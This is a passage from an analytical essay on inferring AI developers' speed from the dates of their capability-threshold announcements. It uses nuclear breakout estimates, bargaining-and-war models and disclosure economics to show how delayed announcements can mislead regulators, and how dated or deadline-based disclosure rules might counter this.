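Analysts also wanted to know Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. They calculated this from the separative work involved, a standard measure of enrichment effort:

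W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

F, P and T are the masses of the uranium fed in, the product and the leftover material, and f, p and t are their shares of uranium-235. Suppose Iran fed in 42 kg at 60% and took out 25 kg at 90%, leaving 17 kg at about 16%. The work would be

25 × 1.76 + 17 × 1.14 − 42 × 0.08 ≈ 60 units.

Making the same 25 kg from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 4,800 units. Going from 60% to 90% takes only about 1% as much work, even though 60% is two-thirds of 90%. The percentages are therefore a very poor guide to how far apart the thresholds are.

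These figures explain why estimates of breakout time fell so sharply. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could enrich uranium with about 5,000 old centrifuges, which could do roughly 4,500 units of work a year. At that rate, 4,800 units would take about 13 months, close to the one year American officials quoted. A plant that could do 10,000 units a year would need about two days if it started with 60% uranium. Officials allowed more time in practice, and in July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

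At that point, the speed at which Iran was accumulating uranium was a poor guide to when it would have enough for a bomb, since it could cross the last threshold in days if its leaders chose to. Breakout time also excludes the work of turning the material into a weapon, which most analysts thought would take months or longer. In 1963, by contrast, China had a preliminary bomb design but was still waiting for uranium.

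### When inspectors lost access

In February 2021 Iran stopped giving IAEA inspectors the extra access they had under the nuclear agreement, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's surveillance cameras. Inspectors could still measure enriched uranium at declared plants, so breakout estimates for those plants remained fairly precise. But they could no longer track how many new centrifuges Iran was building, and analysts became less sure that it had no hidden plant.

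The quarterly series effectively ended in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg for 13 June was an estimate based on Iran's earlier reports. By November the agency said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the stockpile, meaning it could no longer account for the material it had previously tracked.

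Estimates of Iran's progress then became much less precise. Within weeks, the Pentagon said the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years, while the head of the IAEA said Iran could restart some enrichment within months. These statements were about different things, and nobody outside Iran could check either against a new stockpile figure. An analyst who kept using the June rate would have added about 180 kg to the estimated stockpile by mid-November, although the bombing had wrecked the main plants that produced the material.

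The Iranian forecasts worked best over a few weeks, when known machines were doing the same job and inspectors were measuring the result. Forecasts of China's hydrogen bomb lacked most of these advantages, and the intervals from earlier countries could not make up for that. Forecasting the next AI threshold from OpenAI's single High-to-Critical interval is closer to the Chinese case, because it assumes that whatever slowed progress between those two levels will also slow the next step. If the main constraint changes from computing power to the need for a new idea, or from research to safeguards, the forecast could be too early or too late.

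## Why a fast developer may hold back its announcements

Even an inaccurate forecast can change what people do. If observers conclude from the dates of a developer's announcements that it is fast, they may respond in ways that cost it money or limit its freedom, so a developer that expects this may prefer to look slow.

### What observers do with an inferred speed

A regulator can respond to an announcement by tightening its rules. In the running example, observers who used the average speed expected the next crossing in eight months, and those who used only the latest interval expected it in six. If the regulator needs seven months to write a rule, the six-month forecast gives it a reason to impose temporary limits at once, before the developer has crossed another threshold.

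A competitor may invest more if it thinks it is close behind, or give up if it thinks it is far behind. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, cite earlier models in which firms are most willing to increase their research when they are close to each other. Because competitors can respond in either way, *Information Hazards in AI Races* concludes that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. A developer with a small lead therefore has more to fear from an accurate estimate of its speed than one with a large lead.

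Governments also react to how fast foreign developers are moving, or might move. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. A government that holds this view may respond with more than spending when it sees a rival speeding up.

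### A promise that a rising power cannot make

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how a rapid shift in power can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off. Two states, one of them growing stronger, bargain over something that yields benefits every year, such as territory. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it permanently, but the fighting destroys part of its value. There is therefore always a peaceful division that both states would prefer to war. However, the rising state cannot commit to respecting that division once it is stronger.

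Suppose the territory yields benefits worth 1 a year, and each state values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A war would destroy 20% of that. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70% × 80% × 20 = 11.2. If it waits, the best it can do this year is keep all the benefits, worth 1. From next year the rising state could expect 70% × 80% = 56% of the benefits by fighting, so it will accept no less, and the declining state keeps 44%. Those later benefits are worth 0.95 × 0.44 × 20 = 8.4, so waiting is worth at most 9.4 in total. This is less than 11.2, so the declining state attacks.

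A permanent 60–40 split would have given the declining state 12 and the rising state 8, while war gives them 11.2 and 4.8. The rising state would promise to take only 40% forever, but the declining state does not believe the promise because the rising state could get 56% next year by threatening to fight.

The same total shift in power is less dangerous when it happens slowly. In the table, the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 30% to 70% in equal yearly steps. During that time, the declining state can keep all the benefits, because the rising state does better by waiting until it is stronger.

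| Years to climb from 30% to 70% | Value of waiting | Value of attacking now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 11.2 | War |
| 4 | 10.9 | 11.2 | War |
| 5 | 11.3 | 11.2 | Peace |

For a single jump in power, Powell derives a simple condition that holds when states care about the future almost as much as the present. War follows if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the value that war destroys. With d at 20%, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. With the discounting in the example, the figure is about 28 points.

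In Powell's model, states know how power will shift, but a government watching a foreign AI developer has to estimate the shift, partly from announcement dates. Powell points out that if two states would fight even if they knew everything about each other, war becomes more likely as they learn more. In the 1930s, Britain made larger and larger concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, and became less willing to accommodate him as it grew more certain of them. Similarly, a third early announcement could convince a rival government that power is shifting too quickly for it to wait.

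Political scientists disagree about how far the argument applies. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that it does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. In the example, peace follows the war because the winner is assumed to take everything for good. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic growth very rarely produces shifts in power that are both large and rapid. AI might be an exception if it suddenly gave one side a military advantage, but the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI that matches people at most tasks would not give any state a reliable way to destroy another's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them.

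In the same collection, Karl Mueller answers that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, fear that a rival is close to achieving one could lead a government to attack first. He also notes that many possible attacks, including cyberattacks and sabotage, could remain covert. Such attacks would be far less destructive than a war, and under Powell's condition, less destructive attacks make smaller shifts in power dangerous. If an attack destroyed 5% of the value at stake, a jump of just over 5 percentage points would be enough. This overstates the danger, because the formula assumes that the attack settles the dispute permanently, and a sabotaged developer could rebuild.

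If Sarah Kreps is right, a fast developer that stays silent to reassure a rival government may lead it to imagine something worse. She argues in her chapter that the main danger is a long period in which states do not know each other's capabilities and may misjudge them. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would give states consistent expectations. Miles Brundage considers speed itself dangerous because competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

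### The ratchet effect

The drawbacks of looking fast create a problem that economists first studied in the Soviet Union. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes how planners there raised a factory's targets for later years once the factory met or exceeded its current one, so managers had a reason not to show that their factories could produce more. Capitalist firms have the same problem when they install new equipment, because employers have to learn from the workers' output how much to expect.

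Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's decision as a balance between a higher reward now and more ambitious targets in the future. Take a simple rule under which a manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target, and the planner then moves the target halfway towards actual output. The manager values next year's money at 80% of this year's. One extra unit of output this year earns 1, but raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. The lost bonuses are worth

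0.8 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.25 + … ≈ 0.67,

so two-thirds of the reward disappears and the manager gains only 0.33 from producing more.

Later economists asked what happens when the authority does not know how productive the firm is and tries to learn it from the firm's results. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole studied this form of the problem in 1985, in work on planning under incomplete information. Laffont and Tirole (1988) emphasised that the authority cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. Contracts are costly to write and cannot cover every situation, so they leave some decisions to one party's discretion, and that party can then use whatever the other has revealed. A regulator that sets safety requirements for AI developers has this kind of discretion. A rival developer has it too, even without a contract.

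An efficient firm that expects tougher terms may therefore produce as little as an inefficient one, so the authority cannot tell them apart. Economists call this pooling. Laffont and Tirole argued that models with only two types of firm understate pooling, and that it is much more important when efficiency can take any value within a range. Developers' speeds also vary along a range, although the logic is easiest to see with two speeds.

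### When a fast developer copies a slow one

Suppose a developer is either fast and crosses a threshold at month 6, or slow and crosses it at month 12, and observers do not know which. A fast developer gains 4 by announcing in month 6 instead of month 12, perhaps because customers sign up earlier. But only a fast developer can announce in month 6, so announcing then reveals that it is fast, and the reactions of regulators and rivals later cause it a loss of 10. With a discount factor of 0.8, that loss counts as 8 today, which is more than the gain of 4, so the fast developer does better to wait until month 12.

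The fast developer waits until month 12 because announcing at once would bring a gain of 4 and a loss of 8. It would announce at once if the penalty for being known as fast were below 5, since at 5 the loss would be 0.8 × 5 = 4, equal to the gain. If it waits, both kinds of developer announce in month 12, so observers learn nothing about speed from the date.

The slow developer can't announce early, because in month 6 it has not crossed the threshold and has nothing true to announce. An early announcement is therefore good evidence of speed. A late one is weak evidence of slowness, since a fast developer may have waited. When developers can choose their dates, an observer should treat the total progress they have announced as a minimum.

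Observers who understand this will also suspect that a late announcer is fast. Suppose the later loss is 10 times the probability they assign to the developer being fast. If they think half of all developers are fast and every fast one waits, an announcement in month 12 leaves that probability at 50%. The fast developer's loss from waiting is then 0.8 × 10 × 50% = 4, the same as its net loss from announcing in month 6 (8 − 4).

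If more than half of developers are fast, the fast ones cannot all wait, because observers would then be so suspicious of late announcers that announcing early would be better. They cannot all announce early either, because observers would then assume that any late announcer was slow, and each fast developer would prefer to wait. In equilibrium, just enough fast developers wait that a late announcer has a 50% chance of being fast.

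| Developers that are fast | Fast developers that wait | Probability that a month-12 announcer is fast | Cost of suspicion to a slow developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 4 |
| 75% | 33% | 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 11% | 50% | 4 |

The fast developer's concealment puts the slow developer under suspicion, even though it announced promptly. The slow developer cannot easily clear itself, because it would have to prove that it had not crossed the threshold earlier.

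A fast developer has less incentive to wait if crossing dates are noisy, because observers may think a developer that announces in month 6 is a slow one that was lucky. The fast developer gains by waiting only if an early date would raise the probability observers assign to its being fast by more than 50 percentage points compared with a late date. A single interval leaves enough uncertainty that many early dates would not have so large an effect. As a series of announcements grows, observers can estimate speed more precisely, and the developer has more to lose from each early date.

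### Evidence that people hold back

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the effect in a laboratory. Over several periods, a firm that saw high output could raise its requirements or cut pay, while the worker had information that the firm lacked. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition, but it nearly disappeared when the researchers introduced competition in the labour market, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

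A worker who can move to another employer has less to fear from showing ability, because a firm that exploits the information may lose the worker. AI developers have some of the same protection, because investors and customers compete for fast developers and so have a reason to reward speed. But a developer cannot easily switch regulators, and it cannot choose its rivals or hostile governments at all. The laboratory result therefore suggests that the ratchet effect will be strongest when those observers are the ones reacting.

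Workplace studies by Mathewson in 1931, Roy in 1952 and Edwards in 1979 documented workers restricting their own output. They support the claim that people hold back when good results bring tougher demands. A factory worker who holds back produces less, but a developer that delays an announcement can keep improving its systems in private. Delay therefore sacrifices less than restricting output, which could make AI developers more inclined to hold back than the factory studies suggest.

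### Paying for prompt disclosure

A regulator that wants prompt announcements can try to make silence less attractive. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2025) studies an agent who privately observes a breakthrough and can prove it happened, but would rather conceal it. The principal, who wants to know, controls how well the agent does over time and can commit to a policy in advance. In one example, a manager hides an employee's new skill so that headquarters will not move the employee to another team.

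Curello and Sinander show that the principal should keep the agent exactly indifferent between disclosing at once, disclosing later and never disclosing. If the agent strictly preferred prompt disclosure, the principal could do better by changing the terms. She could cut the reward, but that would leave her worse off if it were already below the level she prefers. In that case, she could treat the agent more generously before disclosure, or raise the reward for disclosing later, without giving the agent a reason to wait.

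In an important special case, where the principal's possible payoffs before the breakthrough lie on a straight line, the best policy is a deadline. The agent gets generous treatment until a set date and poor treatment afterwards. An agent who discloses at time t before the deadline T gets a constant benefit, for good, of

X(t) = (1 − e^(−r(T−t))) × u₀ + e^(−r(T−t)) × u*,

where u₀ is the generous treatment, u* is the poor treatment and r is the discount rate. The reward is a weighted average of the two, and moves towards the poor one as the deadline approaches.

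Imagine a regulator that applies this policy to AI developers. Light oversight is worth 10 a month to a developer, and the strict regime after a deadline at month 24 is worth 2. At a discount rate of 5% a month, the policy gives these lasting benefits:

| Month of disclosure | Monthly benefit from then on |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 5.6 |
| 18 | 4.1 |
| 24 or later | 2.0 |

A developer that crosses a threshold in month 6 can disclose it then and receive 6.7 a month. If it waits until month 12, it receives 10 a month for six months and 5.6 a month after that. At the 5% discount rate, the two options are worth the same, so it gains nothing by waiting.

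The deadline works because the generous treatment comes first. If the same total benefit were spread evenly over time, a developer would still have plenty to gain from staying silent in later months. Giving the benefit early makes that gain shrink quickly, so the regulator can obtain disclosure with a smaller reward. Curello and Sinander compare this to unemployment insurance in Germany and France, which pay a generous benefit until a deadline and a low one afterwards. Outside the special case, the treatment may decline gradually, as unemployment benefits do in Italy.

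A deadline also hurts developers that have found nothing. After month 24, the regulator puts a slow developer under the same strict regime as one that is hiding that it has crossed the threshold, because it cannot tell them apart. Curello and Sinander accept this as a loss, since after the deadline the principal (here, the regulator) makes the agent (the developer) worse off than would be efficient.

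In the earlier two-type example, the regulator could instead offer a payment of slightly more than 4 for announcing in month 6, which would make the fast developer announce at once. The slow developer could not claim the payment because it could not prove that it had crossed the threshold.

The policy rests on conditions that may not hold for AI regulators. The agent in the theoretical model cannot use the breakthrough without the principal's knowledge, but a developer can use an unreleased AI model in its own research. The principal must also keep her promise of lenient treatment after learning of the breakthrough, yet the ratchet effect arises because authorities have trouble keeping such promises. A regulator's reward must also outweigh reactions it does not control, including those of competitors and foreign governments. The theoretical model has only one breakthrough, whereas a developer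 with several thresholds ahead of it would also consider how announcing each one promptly would affect estimates of its speed.

### Reasons to announce early

Some responses to speed benefit the developer. In the two-type example, suppose being known as fast still costs the developer 10 later but also brings 6 in cheaper funding. The net cost falls to 4, below the cut-off of 5, so the fast developer announces in month 6. Observers can then tell the two types apart, since a developer that is silent in month 6 must be slow.

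Developers do publicise capabilities they could have kept private. In September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Two days later it made public a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and credited it to an unreleased model stronger than Astra. Whatever OpenAI's motive, such news can attract investors and staff, and it gives rivals early notice of what is coming.

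A developer may also want rivals to know that it is ahead. Song and Zhao list several reasons economists and legal scholars have given for firms to disclose partial results in patent races. Firms may want to signal strength and commitment, persuade cautious competitors to drop out, or publish an idea so that nobody else can patent it. The first two tactics work best for a firm with a large lead, since a close rival may respond by investing more.

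In Song and Zhao's model, the same firm might announce an early success and hide a later one. Two firms compete on a project with two stages, and neither knows whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but its competitor can then start on the second stage too. If the firm keeps the solution secret, it can work on the second stage alone, but risks having to share the first reward. Research on the first stage costs money, and either firm can leave at any time.

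The firms become more pessimistic as time passes without a success. Suppose each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the first stage is possible, and that if it is, each firm would solve it at a rate of 0.1 a month. After six months of failure, a firm that knew only its own results would put the chance at 35%. If it also knew that its competitor would have announced a success but had announced nothing, it would put the chance at 23%.

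In the only equilibrium where both firms follow the same strategy, a firm that succeeds early discloses its success at once. It would gain little by waiting, because its competitor will not give up for a long time. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet, hoping that its competitor will soon give up. A firm that has not succeeded by a certain time gives up.

A developer that announces an AI threshold gives away less than the firms in this model, because it does not disclose its solution. But the announcement reveals that the step is possible, which could keep a discouraged competitor in the race. A fast developer therefore has a reason to stay silent when its rivals are close to abandoning an approach that it knows will work. Song and Zhao contrast their result with work by Bobtcheff and others, in which firms withhold a solution at first and disclose it once it has matured. That pattern may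 fit a developer whose model is impressive but not ready to sell.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes the related assumption that AI firms' internal capabilities become visible and generate profits and risk only after a lag. If most of the money arrives when a model is released, a developer gives up less immediate benefit by concealing a crossing in the months before. An early announcement is worth more if investors pay for evidence of future products.

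Competitors may also change their plans because of results they cannot yet see. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race in which each investment produces its result only after a fixed lag. An investor has to consider whether the innovation is possible and whether someone else's earlier work is about to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the innovation is possible and that, if it is, others have been investing fully with a success rate of 0.1 a month. The chance that the innovation is possible and nobody else gets there first is then 37% with a three-month lag and 15% with a one-year lag.

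When the lag is long enough, investors pause, then resume as the risk of being beaten falls. A developer known for keeping results secret might discourage competitors in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because, in the model, the lag comes from the technology and everyone can see how much others have invested. Competitors who cannot see a silent developer's investment might just as easily conclude that it has nothing to announce.

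Concealing progress can even help people who are working together. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) models partners who divide their effort between improving a shared technology and using it. A small improvement makes the technology more profitable to use, so the partners may all do less research and end up worse off than without the improvement. Letting them discard or conceal small improvements increases their effort and benefits them all. Developers that share safety research could face a similar problem if a modest result persuades everyone that the work is nearly done.

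### Warnings that rivals do not trust

A developer might announce a dangerous capability early to persuade others to be careful. But competitors have reason to doubt a warning from the leader, because the leader benefits if they slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two AI laboratories, each with a private system that warns it of danger. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

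In the model, each laboratory tolerates too much risk before acting because it fears losing its place in the race, so even a compelling warning may not lead the laboratories to act together. A laboratory that discloses selectively to make a danger look worse can also undermine trust in the evidence they share. A warning is most credible when the other laboratory is close to being able to verify it independently. Rivals may therefore find it hardest to believe a developer with a large lead, even though its warnings would come earliest.

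Even developers who accept that a danger is real may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything. A limited disaster that made everyone more worried would barely slow such a race unless it also changed the rewards, for example by making developers liable for harm. Developers with certain beliefs about their rivals would speed up. If a disaster would slow the race so little, an announcement that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold would probably slow it even less.

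Prompt announcements could help developers stop together if each could quickly see that the other had stopped. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a model of two competing firms in which the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With low trust, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and better monitoring can at first make stopping harder to sustain. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, early stopping becomes possible again.

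Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately. In an illustrative calculation, three competing laboratories get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. Full and immediate publication would slow them to the same pace without the rule, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added.

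In Gan's model, restraint by a single laboratory does not slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speed. Even if every developer announced threshold crossings promptly, the announcements would not have the effect of full publication. Competitors would learn when the leader crossed a threshold and how quickly its lead was growing, but not the methods it used, so the leader would keep its advantage.

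## What delaying an announcement hides

A developer that wants to look slower than it is can announce every crossing truthfully but late. How much this hides depends on how the delay changes from one announcement to the next and on what observers know about the delay. The examples below again use the developer that crosses thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 points in months 10, 18 and 24, with σ² at 0.5 per month. Under the prompt rule, observers estimate its speed at 1.25 ± 0.14 points a month.

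### The same delay every time

Suppose the developer announces every crossing exactly six months late. The announcements come in months 16, 24 and 30, so they are 8 and 6 months apart, just as the crossings were. An observer who knows about the delay subtracts six months from each date and gets the same estimate of speed as before, with the same error and the same weak sign of acceleration.

An observer who doesn't know about the delay and divides 30 points by 30 months will get a speed of 1.0, which is too low. Measuring from the first announcement cancels the delay and still gives 1.43 points a month, as under the prompt rule. The error from ignoring the delay also shrinks with time. If the developer continues at 1.25 points a month, it will reach 125 points around month 100 and announce this in month 106, and the observer's estimate will have risen to 1.18.

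The delay does hide the present level. In month 30, an observer who knows the length of the delay can work out that the developer was at 30 points in month 24. The best guess for its level now is 30 + 6 × 1.25 = 37.5 points. This guess could be wrong because of luck since month 24, and because the estimate of speed is itself uncertain. If L is the delay and s is the standard error of the speed, the variance is

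σ²L + L²s² = 0.5 × 6 + 36 × 0.0208 = 3.75,

so the standard deviation is about 1.9 points. Other delays give these figures at the time of the third announcement:

| Delay (months) | Best guess of present level | Give or take (points) | The same error in months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 45 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 60 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

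A six-month delay therefore leaves the observer unsure of only about a month and a half of progress, because most of the progress in those six months was predictable. As the record gets longer, the error in the estimated speed shrinks towards zero, but the random variation in progress since the last known crossing remains. With a six-month delay, the uncertainty about the level therefore never falls below 1.7 points.

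If observers don't know how long the delay was, they know much less about the developer's level. Suppose they think the delay could be anything from zero to 12 months. At 1.25 points a month, the developer's level in month 30 could be anywhere from 30 to 45 points, even before they allow for luck.

A constant delay also gives observers less warning. Under the prompt rule, they would forecast in month 24 that the developer will reach 40 points in month 32, eight months later. With the delay, they make the same forecast in month 30, only two months before the forecast crossing, and there is about an 11% chance that the crossing has already happened. A regulator that needs seven months to write a rule would have had time under the prompt rule but not with the delay, unless it had acted on an earlier, less accurate forecast.

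### Delays that vary at random

Now suppose each delay is equally likely to be anywhere between three and nine months. The average is still six months, with a standard deviation of 1.7 months. If the three delays are 3, 8 and 5 months, the announcements come in months 13, 26 and 29. The crossings were 8 and 6 months apart, but the announcements are 13 and 3 months apart, so the developer seems to have sped up much more than it did.

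The error in each announced interval is the later announcement's delay minus the earlier one's. Its standard deviation is √2 × 1.7, or about 2.4 months, which is more than the 1.6 months of variation due to luck in an eight-month interval. When an observer adds up consecutive intervals, however, the delays in the middle cancel. Only the first and last delays remain, so the error in the total still has a standard deviation of about 2.4 months after 20 announcements.

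The table shows the error in the estimated average interval for a developer with a constant speed of 1.25. The observer estimates the average by dividing the time between the first and last announcements by the number of intervals.

| Number of intervals | Error with prompt announcements | Error with random delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 21% |
| 4 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.0% |
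| 20 | 4.5% | 4.7% |

With one or two intervals, random delays make an estimate of speed much worse, but by the tenth they hardly matter.

A change in the pace of progress is easier to hide. An observer who compares two neighbouring intervals counts the delay of the middle announcement twice, because it lengthens the first interval and shortens the second. The error in the comparison is about 4.2 months, while the true intervals differ by only two months. This error doesn't grow either, so an observer can overcome it by comparing longer stretches of the record. But that takes years, and a developer that has just begun to accelerate may need to hide the acceleration only for a while.

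### Announcements that include the date of the crossing

The developer can hide its dates only if the announcement leaves them out. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) compares evidence that carries a verifiable date with evidence that doesn't. Medical test results and audit reports usually show when they were produced. But a sales team can hold back a deal that is ready to close until the next reporting period, and the recorded date won't show when the customer was ready to buy.

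In their model, a hidden condition is either good or bad and switches at random. At some point the sender receives one piece of proof about it and chooses when to show the proof. The sender wants observers to believe that the condition is good now. If the proof is dated, the sender discloses good news at once, because waiting would not make the news look newer and would leave observers with a lower opinion in the meantime. The sender holds back bad news until it is so old that revealing it no longer makes the present look worse.

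When news is undated, the sender may gain by holding back good news and presenting it later as fresh. If a good condition has a 5% chance each month of turning bad permanently, proof that it was good six months ago supports only a 74% belief that it is still good, while fresh proof supports 100%. If observers start out optimistic and the sender is patient enough, the sender first withholds good news, then releases it at random moments, and after a certain date discloses everything at once.

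The sender cannot release all its old news on a single date. Observers would discount everything released that day as probably old, so a sender with good news would do better to wait slightly longer, when observers would think it was new.

For AI capabilities, age has the opposite effect. A developer's best system does not get worse, so an earlier crossing implies more progress since. If a developer announces in month 30 that it crossed 30 points in month 24, this suggests a current level of 37.5, compared with 30 if it crossed that day. A developer that wants to look advanced therefore has reason to give the date, and one that wants to look slow has reason to leave it out.

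A regulator could require every announcement to include the date the threshold was crossed. It could then work out the true intervals between crossings, however long the delays, although it would still hear of each crossing late. The accuracy of the dates would depend on the developer's testing.

### Delays that grow

To make its progress look slower over a long period, a developer has to delay each announcement by more than the last. Suppose the developer in the example wants to appear to gain 1.0 point a month, so it announces each threshold on the date a developer with that speed would reach it. In the table, its actual speed is assumed to stay at 1.25 points a month after month 24.

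| Threshold (points) | Crossing (month) | Announcement (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 30 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 40 | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |

Observers who assume the announcements were prompt will calculate a speed of 1.0 and see no acceleration. More announcements would correct the error if the delays were random, but they won't here because the delay grows in proportion to the record.

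The method works only if observers do not know how much the developer is stretching its dates. If they knew that every date was 25% too late, they could divide the dates by 1.25 and recover the true speed. But they could know the developer's general rule without knowing the stretch. For example, if every developer with a speed above 1.0 announces on the dates in the table, an observer who knows this learns only that the speed is at least 1.0. This is pooling again, over a whole series of announcements.

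A developer that understates its speed by delaying announcements has to hide more and more progress. When it announces 100 points in month 100, its systems are already at about 125, so it has secretly crossed two further thresholds. Hiding acceleration is harder still, because the gap grows with the square of time. Suppose the developer's speed is 1.25 points a month in month 24 and rises by 0.04 every month, as the dates seemed to suggest, while its announcements imply a constant 1.25. The gap would be about 12 points two years later and 46 points four years later. The larger the gap, the more likely a leak, a product or an outside test will contradict the announcements.

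The dates in the table are also too evenly spaced. With σ² at 0.5, a developer whose true speed was 1.0 would take ten months per threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 months. Any one interval would have an 18% chance of falling within half a month of ten, and five in a row would do so less than once in 5,000 times. To fake a lower speed convincingly, the developer would also have to vary the intervals as much as chance would.

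### Keeping observers just below the point of action

Some developers may care less about observers' estimates than about what observers do, such as imposing limits or starting a rival project. In *Beeps*, Ely worked out how long to delay a message to postpone such a response for as long as possible. His example is a worker who stops work to check her email once she thinks a message is probably waiting. Her employer, who wants her to keep working, sees each email arrive and controls the beep that announces it.

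Emails arrive at random at a constant rate λ. The worker carries on as long as she puts the probability of a waiting email at p* or less. If the computer never beeps, her estimate after t months is 1 − e^(−λt), which rises steadily and reaches p* after

t* = −ln(1 − p*) / λ.

At that point she stops to check. If the computer beeps as soon as an email arrives, she knows during any silence that nothing is waiting. She works until the first email, which arrives after an average time of 1/λ.

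The employer does better by delaying the beep by exactly t*. Once t* has passed without a beep, the worker knows that no email had arrived as of t* ago. The probability that one has arrived since is 1 − e^(−λt*), which equals p*. Her estimate stays at p* as the silence continues, because she is always uncertain about only the last t*. She therefore keeps working until the beep, which comes after 1/λ + t* on average.

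Now replace the worker with a regulator that will impose limits once it thinks it more likely than not that a developer has crossed a threshold, so p* is 50%. If crossings come at random once every eight months on average, λ is 0.125 and t* is 0.693/0.125, or 5.5 months. The rules compare as follows:

| Developer's rule | Average time before the regulator acts (months) |
|---|---|
| Never announce | 5.5 |
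| Announce at once | 8.0 |
| Announce at once with 80% probability, otherwise never | 9.4 |
| Announce after 5.5 months | 13.5 |

Ely proves that no rule does better than the delayed announcement if the discloser commits to it in advance. Complete silence is the developer's worst choice, because nothing then stops the regulator's suspicion from rising.

If something else raises the regulator's suspicion above p*, the developer can no longer wait in every case. Suppose a leak makes the regulator 60% sure that the developer has crossed the threshold. Under the best rule, a developer that has crossed then announces at once a third of the time. An immediate announcement is therefore 20% likely overall, and if none comes, the regulator's estimate falls back to 50%.

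Ely's worker acts on her current beliefs without considering what she will learn later. According to Ball, an earlier version of Ely's work found that the best rule would be the same if she looked ahead, but only because she has just two actions to choose from.

### Why the delayed beep does not hide speed

Ely's rule hides an event from a worker who knows its rate, λ, from the beginning. In the basic model, only one change matters, from an empty inbox to one with an email waiting. Observers of a developer see several announcements and are trying to learn λ itself, the rate at which the developer crosses thresholds.

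If crossings keep coming at the same rate and the developer announces each one 5.5 months late, the intervals between announcements are the same as those between crossings. Suppose observers initially consider average intervals of 8 and 16 months equally likely. If the announcements then come 8 months apart on average, they should put the probability of the faster rate at 64% after three intervals, 87% after ten and 98% after twenty. Observers learn slowly because crossings that happen completely at random are much less regular than those in the Brownian model.

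How long the developer can wait depends on observers' estimate of λ. If they think crossings come every 16 months, the developer can delay for 11 months before they become 50% sure of a crossing. Once they know the true figure is eight months, they become 50% sure after only 5.5 months. If the developer still waited 11 months, observers would be 75% sure by the end of each silence, and they would act without waiting for an announcement. The longest delay is inversely proportional to λ, so a developer that crosses thresholds twice as often can hide each crossing for only half as long.

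Regular progress shortens the delay even more. In the Brownian example, with a speed of 1.25, suspicion grows quickly once the expected eight months have passed. To keep suspicion at 50%, the developer could wait about two months when announcing in the eighth month, but less than one month by the tenth. Delay therefore protects a developer most when its crossings are hard to predict.

### Reports that start late and catch up

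In Ely's basic model, the hidden fact is whether an email has arrived. Ball studied a hidden quantity that can take any value and changes continuously, as a developer's capability level does. The sender always sees its current value and commits in advance to a rule for reporting it.

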